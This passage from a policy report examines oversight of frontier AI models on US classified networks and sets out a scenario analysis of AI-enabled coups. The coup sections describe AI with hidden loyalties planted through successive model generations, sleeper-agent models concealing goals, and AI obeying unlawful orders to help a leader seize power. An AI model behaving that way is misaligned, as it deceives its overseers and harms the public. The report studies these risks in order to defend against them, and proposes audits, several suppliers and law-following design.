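President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026, when he signed NSPM-11. The new text forbids security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance ...". The surveillance ban adds little, since unlawful surveillance was already illegal. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, but it doesn't list high-risk uses or set a minimum test that models must pass. It also says that it gives nobody a right they could enforce in court.

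Some experts are less worried. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote half of the Council on Foreign Relations assessment, sees "more continuity than change", because both presidents wanted a human chain of command to be accountable for AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the June directives as a turn towards caution after a year of giving companies a relatively free hand. Both have a point about the memorandum's aims, but commanders can be held accountable for misuse only if someone discovers it, and the old framework gave overseers more to review.

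Trump ordered a replacement, giving the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for these systems, and the White House budget office until 3 September to issue an AI governance policy with reporting requirements. It is unclear whether they have. A week after NSPM-11, Trump signed a second memorandum, on the committee's structure and the NSA director's role as "national manager" for these systems (White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*). The NSA is therefore close to the process of writing rules that will apply to its own models.

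Civilian agencies have firmer rules. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, sets minimum practices for high-impact AI and requires agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The memorandum exempts national security systems, and its inventory requirement doesn't cover the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. The published inventories therefore don't include military uses such as helping to choose bombing targets.

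Congress has added a few duties. Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to form a team to assess AI models, write a common framework by June 2027 and assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The models that went onto classified networks in 2026 will probably be obsolete by then. Another clause requires the department to notify Congress when it waives its senior review of an autonomous weapon. The intelligence part of the same act extends the intelligence agencies' AI policies to publicly available models that suppliers host in classified environments. That clause closely fits these deployments, but its strength depends on policies the agencies must now rewrite to match NSPM-11.

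The year's spending laws did less. According to the summary in Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026), their defence items on AI concern cooperation with allies and education partnerships. The only item it lists about intelligence gathering is a request that the Treasury report how it uses AI in such programmes and how it could use more.

Congress has not finished the defence act for 2027. The House narrowly passed its version in July, the Senate never voted on its own version, and negotiators were still working on a compromise in late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. If Congress doesn't pass the act before the new Congress convenes on 3 January, the bills expire and the committees start again.

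| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Effect on classified models |
|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 and its framework (October 2024) | Rescinded 5 June 2026 | Banned some uses; required extra checks and a yearly list |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | In force | General principles; commanders accountable |
| AI governance policy ordered by NSPM-11 | Due 3 September; no confirmed publication | Would cover them |
| Budget office memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | In force | Exempts them |
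| 2026 defence and intelligence acts | In force | Pentagon assessments due by 2028; intelligence policies extended to hosted models |
| 2027 defence act | Under negotiation | House version would create incident reporting |

### What prototype agreements leave out

The Pentagon bought its frontier models through prototype agreements, which Congress created to attract companies that were unwilling to deal with defence paperwork. The Pentagon can award these agreements without the usual form of competition, and losing bidders have much less scope to protest.

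If the department chose the prototype's supplier competitively and the prototype succeeds, the law lets the department go straight to production without another competition. A small experiment can therefore become a large programme, and rivals can compete only at the start, before anyone knows what the product will do.

Little of this reaches Congress automatically. When the department signed the four agreements of 2025, the law required advance notice to the defence committees for prototype agreements above $500 million. The four were worth $200 million each, so that rule covered none of them, although their combined value exceeded the threshold. The companies' work later expanded through amendments. The Intercept found new deliverables in later versions of the contracts, but the government had redacted their descriptions as military or company secrets. OpenAI's move onto classified networks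 also came through an amendment.

Ordinary procurement rules would have made it easier for someone outside the department to force a review. But they deal mostly with price, fairness and record-keeping, and a conventional contract could still have omitted any test of how a model behaves.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, provides one good example of a review that worked. In 2018 it upheld Oracle's protest against a cloud deal that the Pentagon had first valued at up to $950 million. The GAO found that the prototype agreement with REAN Cloud had not provided for production, and that the prototype was unfinished when the department awarded the follow-on deal. But Oracle protested because it wanted the business. A competitor has no reason to complain that a model will help with unlawful surveillance, and the people under surveillance cannot file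 a protest.

### Who tested the models

In summer 2025, shortly after the four awards, a reporter asked the Pentagon's AI office whether and how it had vetted the models for military use. An official said the department was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle" and would assess risks during the prototype work, but declined to elaborate, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

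Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, thought this was a missed opportunity. When he ran the center, he made a point of discussing testing in public without revealing anything sensitive. He said the office could have promised to work with the companies on testing. The refusal doesn't prove that nobody tested the models, but the public has no evidence that anyone did before the awards.

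Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued that the usual tests take much longer than the awards did, and that the models would probably fail the standards for critical military systems. She acknowledged that some experiments and research contracts may not require such testing. That exception matters here because a prototype agreement is by definition an experiment. The department has since put the models into daily use, and it's not clear whether or when the exception ended.

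Khlaaf also pointed to Grok, which praised Hitler in July 2025 after xAI changed its system instructions. A test before that change might have found nothing wrong. Testers therefore need to repeat their work whenever a developer changes the model, its instructions or its filters, and a single approval at purchase gives little assurance.

Testers also learn more when they have the weights, because they can look inside the model and try retraining it. Shanahan said that sharing them would be "a big deal" for the government. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop that the company does not share its weights. If this also applied to classified deployments, the department could evaluate Claude only by asking it questions, as an outsider would.

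In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the department's most independent testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, by about half, to 46 people. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. Congress created it in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions and to report the results to lawmakers. The office concentrates on major programmes and might never have tested a chatbot, so the cut did not end an existing check on these models, but it weakened the office best placed to create one.

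Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in his half of the Council on Foreign Relations assessment that Biden's approach relied on voluntary tests at a civilian standards agency. In NSPM-11, Trump instead asked the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence for standard testing methods by early October, which would go to White House advisers before any publication. Nguyen considers this a precise standard. The weakness is that the agencies that want the models would also judge them.

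The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if money is available. The Pentagon generally cannot start new programmes until Congress passes full-year funding, so the range may have to wait.

### Lawyers and inspectors general

Agency lawyers are the overseers closest to classified use. They hold the clearances and can tell a commander that a plan is illegal before anyone carries it out. But their advice is usually secret, and the commander's superiors can replace them. Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. Lawyers can also assess only what officials describe to them. If an officer asks whether he may search data that the department already owns, but doesn't mention that an AI agent will run 100,000 searches overnight, the lawyer may give a sound answer to that question that is badly wrong for the actual programme.

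On paper, inspectors general are the strongest internal check. Each large agency has one, who can demand documents, interview staff and report to Congress, including on classified programmes. In January 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general published an evaluation of how the department managed contracts for Project Maven, its AI programme for analysing drone footage.

The Secretary of Defense may stop an inspector general's investigation that touches on operational plans, intelligence or certain other secrets, although Congress must be told within 30 days. Inspectors general also have less job security than the law intended. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The secretary's power and the risk of dismissal could discourage an inspector general from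 investigating the department's use of Claude in Iran.

### Congress

The law requires the President to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon, including its secret programmes. No other outside body can both ask for the unredacted contracts and decide how much money the department gets.

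However, an agency can satisfy the general duty to inform without mentioning which model it uses, what the model refuses, or who can switch off a filter, so lawmakers have to know enough to ask. Even when a statute specifically required the Pentagon to discuss milder measures in its letters about Anthropic's designation, the letters left that discussion out.

*The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department*, a War on the Rocks article by authors who advise clients on defence policy, argues that Congress has neglected this oversight since January 2025. It also says that the administration has denied Congress's authority to impose some requirements of the 2026 defence act, or has refused to follow them. If the administration did the same with the AI clauses, Congress could not directly force it to comply and would have to withhold money, hold hearings or impeach someone.

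Companies might tell Congress what the department will not, but that route is now more restricted too. In November 2026 Trump directed federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House when Congress sends them requests about their government work, and to work with the White House on those requests. The item in Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA* doesn't say that he forbade them to answer. But if a committee asked OpenAI for the oversight section of its contract, the White House would learn of the request and could press for a narrow reply.

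The elections of 3 November may change oversight more than any of the pending bills. Democrats won both chambers and will take over the committees in January. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants to revive its investigations subcommittee and examine "contracts and other financial support awarded to private companies", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The law firm's summary doesn't mention AI, but the 2025 agreements would fit his description. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats intend to review contracting from the administration's first two years.

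The GAO does much of Congress's detailed checking, and its auditors can hold clearances. It can examine the records of companies with large prototype agreements, with some exceptions, but it cannot sue for records about foreign intelligence. In 2022 it reported on a Pentagon inventory of more than 600 AI projects that left out classified ones. If the GAO were asked today how many classified systems contain a frontier model, it would have no public list to start from.

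### The surveillance court and the privacy board

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of 11 federal judges who meet in secret. They approve certain kinds of surveillance inside the United States and the rules for searching the data it collects. Those rules would apply whether an analyst searched the data directly or used a model.

The court can find abuse. A 2022 opinion, which the government declassified in 2023, records more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of one such database. The judges learned of them because Justice Department officials audited the logs and reported what they found. AI agents would also leave logs and might be easier to audit than people, but someone in the executive branch would still have to read the logs and tell the court.

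The court does not oversee most of what this report describes. It does not review location data that the government buys from brokers, most surveillance of foreigners abroad, or military targeting. It also doesn't approve AI models, so an agency could replace a model that refuses some requests with one that refuses none, and would not have to tell the judges unless the change affected the search rules.

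The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could in principle fill some of that gap. This five-member agency reviews counterterrorism programmes and has access to classified information. In 2014 it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a proper legal basis, and Congress ended that programme in its original form the next year. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with one member and no quorum. There is no public sign that it has examined a government version of a frontier model.

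### Ordinary courts and information requests

The Anthropic cases show that courts will examine a classified AI programme when a company has lost business over it. Challenging one is much harder for an individual. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations could not challenge a surveillance law because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to. A person whose name a model put on a secret list would have the same difficulty. Even if she got a hearing, the government could claim that the evidence was a state secret, and judges usually defer to such claims.

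The Freedom of Information Act has led to more disclosure than any formal overseer has. The Intercept, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued under the law and obtained the 2025 agreements and the disputed papers on refusals. But agencies may withhold properly classified material and companies' confidential business information, and the redactions in this case covered most of what an overseer would want to read. The law also applies only to existing documents, so requests under it can't show how a model behaves.

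### A secret programme that the overseers missed

The United States has previously tried to oversee a secret surveillance programme by telling only a few people about it. On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some communications into and out of the country without the surveillance court's approval. The programme was renewed roughly every 45 days and continued until early 2007. In July 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies published an unclassified report that shows who knew about it.

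The senior Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee, four people in all, received the first congressional briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme three weeks after it began. By January 2007 the NSA's directors had given 49 briefings to lawmakers and their staff, including those held after the New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when the programme began, told the inspectors general that no lawmaker had ever suggested stopping it.

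Royce Lamberth, the presiding judge, was the only one of the surveillance court's 11 judges to learn of the programme in January 2002. Officials told his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, when she took over in May 2002, and the rest of the court did not learn of it until January 2006.

Lawmakers who did know could do little about it. Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand in July 2003 because he could not share the matter with a typist or consult his staff. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't evaluate what he had heard. A senator briefed privately on a retrained model's refusal rates would be in a similar position, and the technology is harder to understand.

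The legal review was just as narrow. At first one lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, wrote the opinions that supported the programme. The department's inspector general called this reliance on one lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate". New lawyers who read the opinions in 2003 and 2004 found serious flaws. James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify part of the programme in March 2004. Bush renewed it anyway, but changed it after Comey and other senior officials prepared to resign.

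The precedent supports both sides of the argument about oversight. Lawyers inside the executive branch forced a change while the programme was still secret, so internal checks can work. But it took more than two years, new people in the right posts and a credible threat to resign together. Lawmakers and judges had formal authority over the programme but, with few exceptions, had no information about it.

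### How Britain differs

In Britain, the three main intelligence agencies need a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to keep and examine a "bulk personal dataset", a collection of records mostly about people of no interest to them. A minister issues the warrant and a senior judge must approve it. The requirement applies however the agency got the data. A British agency that bought location records for a million phones from a broker would still need a warrant, while a US agency might not. The judge would consider the purpose of the search, which an AI developer's filter often cannot detect.

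People who suspect unlawful surveillance can go to a special court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. It can examine secret evidence itself, so claimants need not prove that the agencies were watching them. In January 2023 the tribunal found that MI5, the domestic security service, had for years broken the rules on handling personal data.

That case is also a warning, because the judges who approved MI5's warrants did not know about the breaches until MI5 disclosed them in 2019. In 2024 Parliament loosened the rules for datasets in which people expect little privacy, partly because the agencies wanted to train AI on them. Neither system requires approval of the models themselves, and the British warrants would not cover an army's use of AI to choose targets. The British rule still suits AI-assisted surveillance better, because it applies to the data whether a person or a model reads it.

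### Proposed remedies

Nguyen wants Congress to write NSPM-11's main elements into law, including its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, its testing requirements and its funding for independent evaluation. The Center for American Progress makes a related case in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, which asks for limits in the 2027 defence act. A statute would remain in force under a new president, who could not rescind it as Trump rescinded NSM-25. But a statute that only repeats the word "unlawful" would leave the executive branch to decide what the law allows, unless Congress named the forbidden uses. Defence officials would object that a fixed list goes out of date and may block something they need in a war.

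Congress could deal with bought data directly. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. The Biden administration opposed it, partly because foreign governments and private firms could still buy the same data. That is true, but a foreign government cannot arrest an American at home. A stronger objection is that agencies find foreign agents in such data and would miss some of them if they needed a warrant.

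Khlaaf proposes an independent assessment of each model before critical use, which has long been standard for military systems. The main objection is delay. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release, so a six-month test would examine a model the department had already replaced. Testers could shorten the process by testing each new version on the same set of lawful and unlawful requests. The department would still have to let someone outside the chain of command see the results.

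The House version of the 2027 act takes a lighter approach. It would create a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, from development to operation, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. This would help with models that leak data or invent facts. It would probably miss the case that worries critics most, in which a model carries out an unlawful order as instructed, because nothing has malfunctioned and there is no incident to report. The bill would also speed up the approval of new models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, and it could do more for deployment than for oversight.

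Congress could also pass a law restoring the yearly list of high-impact uses and requiring agencies to send it, in classified form, to the intelligence and armed services committees. This would take few resources and would give inspectors, auditors and lawmakers the starting point they lack. Agencies could object that the list would be a target for foreign spies, but committees already manage that risk for covert operations. Agencies could also define "high-impact" so narrowly that the list was nearly empty, which is harder to prevent without someone who can compare the list with the systems actually running.

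Lawmakers' most reliable tool against an unwilling executive is their control of funding. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the Senate's 2027 bill already restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. Congress could similarly hold back AI funds until it received the contracts and test results. Withholding funds can hurt legitimate work along with the programme in question, and a president can veto the bill. The department had obligated only about $2 million to OpenAI under its prototype agreement by March 2026, so a threat to that budget line alone would worry neither the department nor OpenAI.

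## Could privileged access help a small group take or keep power?

An official who ignored Congress and the courts would still need people to carry out his orders, and some might refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most detailed argument that AI could remove that need. It came out in April 2025, before Anthropic announced Claude Gov and before the Pentagon signed its agreements with four developers. It concerns future systems, so its premises need to be compared with what agencies have deployed.

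In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups. In a military coup, officers use troops to seize power suddenly and illegally. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on his power one by one, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy to authoritarian rule. He thinks mature democracies resist military coups well but are less secure against executive ones. A head of state already commands the agencies that have government versions of AI models, so privileged access would probably help him more than it would help a rebellious general.

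### The three premises

Forethought's first premise is that AI systems could be loyal to the people who run an institution. Today even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse some orders. Forethought doesn't expect AI to obey leaders blindly by default, and it expects public pressure for systems that follow the law. But leaders have reasons to push for obedient systems, and a crisis weakens scrutiny.

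In one of their scenarios, a country facing a powerful rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developer trains them to follow both him and the law without specifying which takes priority. In some situations the robots then carry out an illegal order. This can happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the robots were bought. Davidson adds on AXRP that current US law might allow someone to program military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief.

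The second premise is that AI could have hidden loyalties, meaning that it appears to serve one party while working for another. Forethought considers the head of an AI company the most likely person to create them. That person could order the AI systems that do the company's research to plant a loyalty in the next model, which would plant it in its successor, and so on until a military bought one of the models. Forethought acknowledges that in 2025 this would have taken a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed, but it becomes easier once AI replaces those colleagues.

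The third premise, exclusive access, is that a few people could have much better tools than everyone else for planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking, even if AI is not deployed across the government. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and companies to restrict dangerous abilities to fewer of their own staff. But company heads could demand unmonitored access to be more productive, and heads of state and military leaders could demand access on national security grounds. Employees would find it hard to stop them.

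Each advantage could help a plotter gain the others. A president with the best AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient AI systems into the army. A company head could use his stronger AI to hide AI systems' loyalty to him from auditors with weaker tools.

Davidson suggests that secretly controlling 10 percent of the military would be enough for a coup if the other 90 percent did nothing. He relies on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and hope nobody contradicts them.

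### The loss of human refusal

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry that doesn't depend on anyone plotting to take power. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If a government is too harsh on the population that its police and army come from, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and units or individuals can refuse particular orders.

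Automating those services would weaken both restraints. It would also improve surveillance, which could let a government stop protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments may see the lack of human resistance as an advantage, since controlled AI systems don't build their own power bases or challenge authority out of conviction. States would also automate because their rivals were, so the check could disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

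American law currently deters subordinates from obeying illegal orders by threatening to punish them. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses Justice Sonia Sotomayor's hypothetical of a president who orders a Navy commando team to assassinate a political rival. Whether or not the president had immunity, the team's members would have a legal duty to refuse. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith calls the threat of prosecuting subordinates "a very powerful check" on executive officials, but that threat does not deter an AI model.

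Refusal has worked better against some orders than others. Davidson says that US military personnel are strongly opposed to breaking the law, and that President Trump met friction when he sought their help in deterring protests. But the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme ran for four years before the press exposed it. People seem more likely to refuse an order to shoot civilians than an order to search a database, especially when the search has been approved in a secret legal memo. Frontier models mostly do work like searching databases, so for now AI is replacing people in work where refusal was already less dependable.

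### Testing the premises against the deployments

The known deployments of 2024 to 2026 meet some of Forethought's conditions and clearly fail others.

| Condition | Does it hold in late 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One developer supplies the key systems | No longer | OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all have classified agreements; Claude had little competition in classified workflows before 2026 |
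| AI replaces the people who use force | No public sign of it | The Pentagon says a human is always involved in critical operational decisions |
| AI replaces office staff who might object | Partly, to an unknown extent | Models do analysis and paperwork, but officials complain of limited tools |
| AI beats top human experts at skills useful for seizing power | Perhaps in parts of hacking; not shown for government versions elsewhere | Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking ability |
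| A few people have much stronger AI than everyone else | Partly, for months at a time | The NSA reportedly had Mythos early, but so did many companies |
| Government versions refuse less | Yes for classified material; otherwise disputed | Anthropic's announcement; the "minimal refusal rates" papers |
| Models put one leader's orders above the law | No public sign of it | No published contract or policy asks for this |
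| Models have hidden loyalties | Nobody outside can know | No published audit of a government version |

The row on one leader's orders is less reassuring than it looks. A leader doesn't need a personally loyal model if the model does whatever any authorised user asks and the leader decides who is authorised. Contracts that allow "all lawful purposes", together with pressure to remove refusals, make a model more obedient to the institution. For someone who controls the institution, that could be nearly as useful as personal loyalty. The contracts exclude unlawful uses, but they can't stop an unlawful order by themselves.

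Forethought's prediction about national security grounds has partly come true. The nearest case is Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand that Anthropic drop its last two limits on Claude. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. It shows that when a single developer refuses, the only result may be that it loses the contract. But Hegseth wanted looser terms for a whole department and its contractors, whereas in Forethought's scenario a leader wants powerful AI for himself, without monitoring. No public evidence shows that any senior official has asked for that.

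The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might hide a restriction in the next version of Claude. This is similar to the concern about hidden loyalties, where a model secretly serves a particular person or group. Both are difficult to detect for much the same reason, which is that a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances can pass a test that never creates them.

### Objections and replies

The first objection comes from Forethought's own text, where Davidson and his co-authors write that AI would need abilities far beyond those of early 2025 to noticeably raise the risk of a coup. They imagine companies running millions or billions of copies by 2030, each better than top human experts, and robots able to replace soldiers. A chatbot that helps a logistics office with paperwork is far less capable than the systems they describe.

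They reply that safeguards have to be ready by the time AI can help with a coup, and that AI could gain this ability quickly. Models have improved a great deal since they wrote. That is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't make today's deployments dangerous in the way they describe.

A better reply is that part of their argument requires only much weaker AI. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people, or enforce minor laws against every opponent while ignoring the same offences by supporters. A model would need only the skills of a competent clerk or analyst. On present evidence, privileged access is more likely to help a leader keep power than help anyone seize it by force.

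Another objection is that institutions and rival agencies still check one another. An NSA director with an unreleased hacking model cannot order an Army brigade into Washington. A federal judge struck down part of the government's action against Anthropic, and the opposition won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. A would-be ruler would have to control or neutralise many bodies at once, and most have their own lawyers, budgets and ambitions.

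These checks make a sudden coup in the United States very unlikely at present, but they work less well when the people in them don't know what is happening. In Singh's account, a majority of the army may oppose a coup and still stand aside because each unit thinks the others have accepted it. Forethought describes a scenario in which officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses, so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support. This would probably be harder to do through GenAI.mil. More than a million people have used it, but it offers chatbots from three companies, and officers in an emergency would probably call each other first.

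An executive coup is harder for institutions to resist because the leader takes control of them. Kulveit and colleagues add that every part of society has the same incentives to automate, so several checks on power may weaken at the same time.

The third objection is that denying American officials good tools could put them behind foreign intelligence services, which will use the best models they can get. It could also leave the strongest AI with company executives.

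Forethought largely accepts this, and warns that overly cautious rules could greatly reduce productivity, which would also make the rules easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. Most of its proposals would let officials keep the tool but add a log, a second approver or another body with the same access. But a second approver takes time, and each extra group with a hacking model is another place it could leak from. A sensible rule would depend on the task. A missile defence crew may have seconds to act, but an office that wants to search a million people's records can usually wait a day for a second signature.

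### Several independent suppliers

Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers, so that one company with a hidden agenda cannot control enough weapons for a coup. The developers' own tools and suppliers must be independent too. If three arms manufacturers all use the same AI model to design their drones, whoever corrupted that model could compromise all three companies' drones. The Pentagon now has several suppliers of models, mainly because it didn't want to depend on one.

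If Davidson's 10 percent figure is right, this remedy needs many more suppliers than the Pentagon has. If three companies each supplied a third of an autonomous force, each would be well above 10 percent. With equal shares, it would take at least 11 suppliers to keep each one below 10 percent. His figure is a rough guess made in conversation, and it assumes that the rest of the force does nothing. Fewer suppliers could be enough if the other systems, or the soldiers alongside them, would actively resist.

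Having several suppliers might help a corrupt official. Suppose each of three models independently refuses an unlawful request 80 percent of the time. With one model, he succeeds 20 percent of the time. If he can try all three, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49 percent. If the agency instead requires all three models to agree before it acts, the chance falls to 0.2^3, or 0.8 percent. Real models share training methods and data, so their refusals would probably overlap and both effects would be smaller. But having several suppliers protects the public from officials only if the agency has a rule for when the models disagree. No published Pentagon agreement contains such a rule.

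### Equal access for those who check

Forethought also wants powerful capabilities to go to several independent groups, including auditors and legislators from all major parties. Where a capability could help someone seize power, it recommends giving these groups the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI among its main risks, and likewise recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across countries.

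Congress and the courts can largely get the same ordinary models as the executive branch, since a senator's staff can buy a subscription to a strong chatbot. The gap is in access to models withheld from the public, such as Mythos. Public accounts of who received Mythos mention companies, the NSA and British agencies, but no congressional committee or court.

Giving a committee a hacking tool might do little good, because the committee would need specialists to use it and would become a tempting target for spies. Even with equal access, a committee might get worse results than an agency. Forethought notes that the best results may depend on large amounts of computing power, which an agency could have and a committee might not.

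One proposal is to give the usage logs to several trusted parties when a capability is too dangerous to share. For Congress and the courts, this seems more suitable than access to the capability itself. A surveillance judge would benefit more from a full log of an AI agent's searches, and a model that could help read it, than from the ability to break into a foreign network. But the agency would have to hand over the complete log, and someone would have to check that it had.

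Executives at AI developers can also have privileged access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers use their most advanced systems internally first and may never release some of them. It recommends access tiers based on need and an oversight board inside each company. These measures would help against a rogue employee, but a board would do much less to restrain a chief executive who can dismiss it.

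### Models that obey the law

A different remedy is to train the model itself to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore the possibility of refusal within the chain of command. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should require AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and to be loyal to their users only within those bounds. Without such a requirement, they fear governments staffed by "AI henchmen" that would follow unlawful orders more readily than human employees do.

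The proposal borrows from the law on employees and other agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that a human agent has an independent duty to obey the law, whatever the employer wants. O'Keefe and colleagues note that current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability, and could look up new statutes or consult lawyers in hard cases, so they do not propose translating statutes into computer code. They think the design matters most in government because legal immunity often protects officials and the state from later lawsuits.

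Law-following also fits the Pentagon's public position surprisingly well. The department wants its models available for all lawful purposes, and a model that followed the law perfectly would refuse only unlawful requests. The dispute would be about mistakes and who interprets the law. A real model would sometimes refuse a lawful request. After the September ruling, a developer that trained those refusals into a model might risk exclusion for manipulating it.

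The hardest part is deciding how a model should interpret an unclear law. Forethought considers three approaches and sees dangers in all of them. The model could infer what whoever wrote the rule intended, but that gives the writer too much power. It could predict what a court or committee would decide, but if every powerful AI deferred to a committee, that committee could take over. Or it could use its own judgement, but clever users would look for loopholes.

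This choice would have mattered for the NSA's programme after September 2001. A model that deferred to the Justice Department's official opinions would have helped, because the department had issued a secret opinion that the programme was legal. One that predicted how judges would rule might have refused. That prediction could also have been wrong, and officials could not have discussed the disagreement with the court, because most of its judges didn't know about the programme.

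An official can hide relevant facts from a law-following model, as he can from a filter, so the model may not detect that a request is illegal. Forethought recommends reviewing logs from many sessions together with information about each user's duties.

Some harmful uses are legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action harmless when a person does it may be harmful when AI does it at superhuman speed or scale. Searching bought location data is a possible example, since existing law may treat tracking a whole city much like looking up one phone. Each of a president's steps towards an executive coup could also be legal on its own.

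For that reason, Forethought wants models to refuse some things the law does not forbid, including help with planting hidden loyalties or evading a developer's security. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude already has a rule against helping with a coup. But the people best placed to stage a coup would use the company's military models, which may lack that rule.

O'Keefe and colleagues have not shown that a model trained this way would keep refusing under pressure from a determined official. Lawfare's later *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* describes the field as still emerging. An agency that held the weights could train the refusals away. A legal requirement would help only if someone outside the agency could test the version the agency actually used.

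### Tests for hidden loyalties

Forethought proposes checking for secret loyalties with an "alignment audit", in which auditors investigate whether a model has objectives it conceals. They would examine the model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code and records from its development. A separate team would try to plant a loyalty in a model, to test whether the developer's security and the auditors could stop it. Forethought also suggests splitting development among teams, so that no one could insert a loyalty alone.

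Another proposal is a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's weights immediately after training. If someone alters the weights later, the code changes. Regular checks would reveal tampering, but not a loyalty instilled during training. A government version would also need a new fingerprint after each legitimate retraining.

These tests are still immature. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Forethought says detecting loyalties needs much more research, and it worries that auditors whose AI is weaker than the developer's could miss a sophisticated loyalty.

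Classified deployments are also harder to audit, because the developer may hold the original training data while the agency holds the secret data used to adjust the model. Neither could then do a complete audit alone, and an independent auditor would need both security clearances and access to the developer's trade secrets. A joint audit seems feasible, but neither the Pentagon nor any developer has announced one.

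### Warning thresholds

Writers who worry about these risks have proposed a few possible warning signs, but most of them are imprecise.

| Source | Threshold or warning sign | What it would say of today's deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | AI surpasses top human experts at skills useful for seizing power | Perhaps close in hacking; no public evidence of this for government versions in strategy, persuasion or weapons design |
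| Forethought | One person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup | No public sign that anyone can |
| Forethought | One developer has a substantial lead over all others | Anthropic led in hacking for a time; no lasting lead across the field |
| Davidson on AXRP | About 10 percent of forces are secretly loyal and the rest stay passive | No sign of it, and outsiders couldn't check |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | AI agents work as well as human experts at any computer task, with a lower bar for policy | The full standard isn't shown to be met; a lower bar could already cover some government agents |
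| Stead and Hobbs | The Anthropic dispute as a warning shot | Already happened |

Forethought says safeguards should generally be in place by the time AI can "meaningfully assist" with a coup. Without a test for that, officials and developers could still be arguing about whether AI had reached that point long after it had. O'Keefe and colleagues don't say exactly when the law should start requiring law-following agents, but they say a less demanding definition than full human competence is probably better for legal purposes, which would make the requirement apply sooner.

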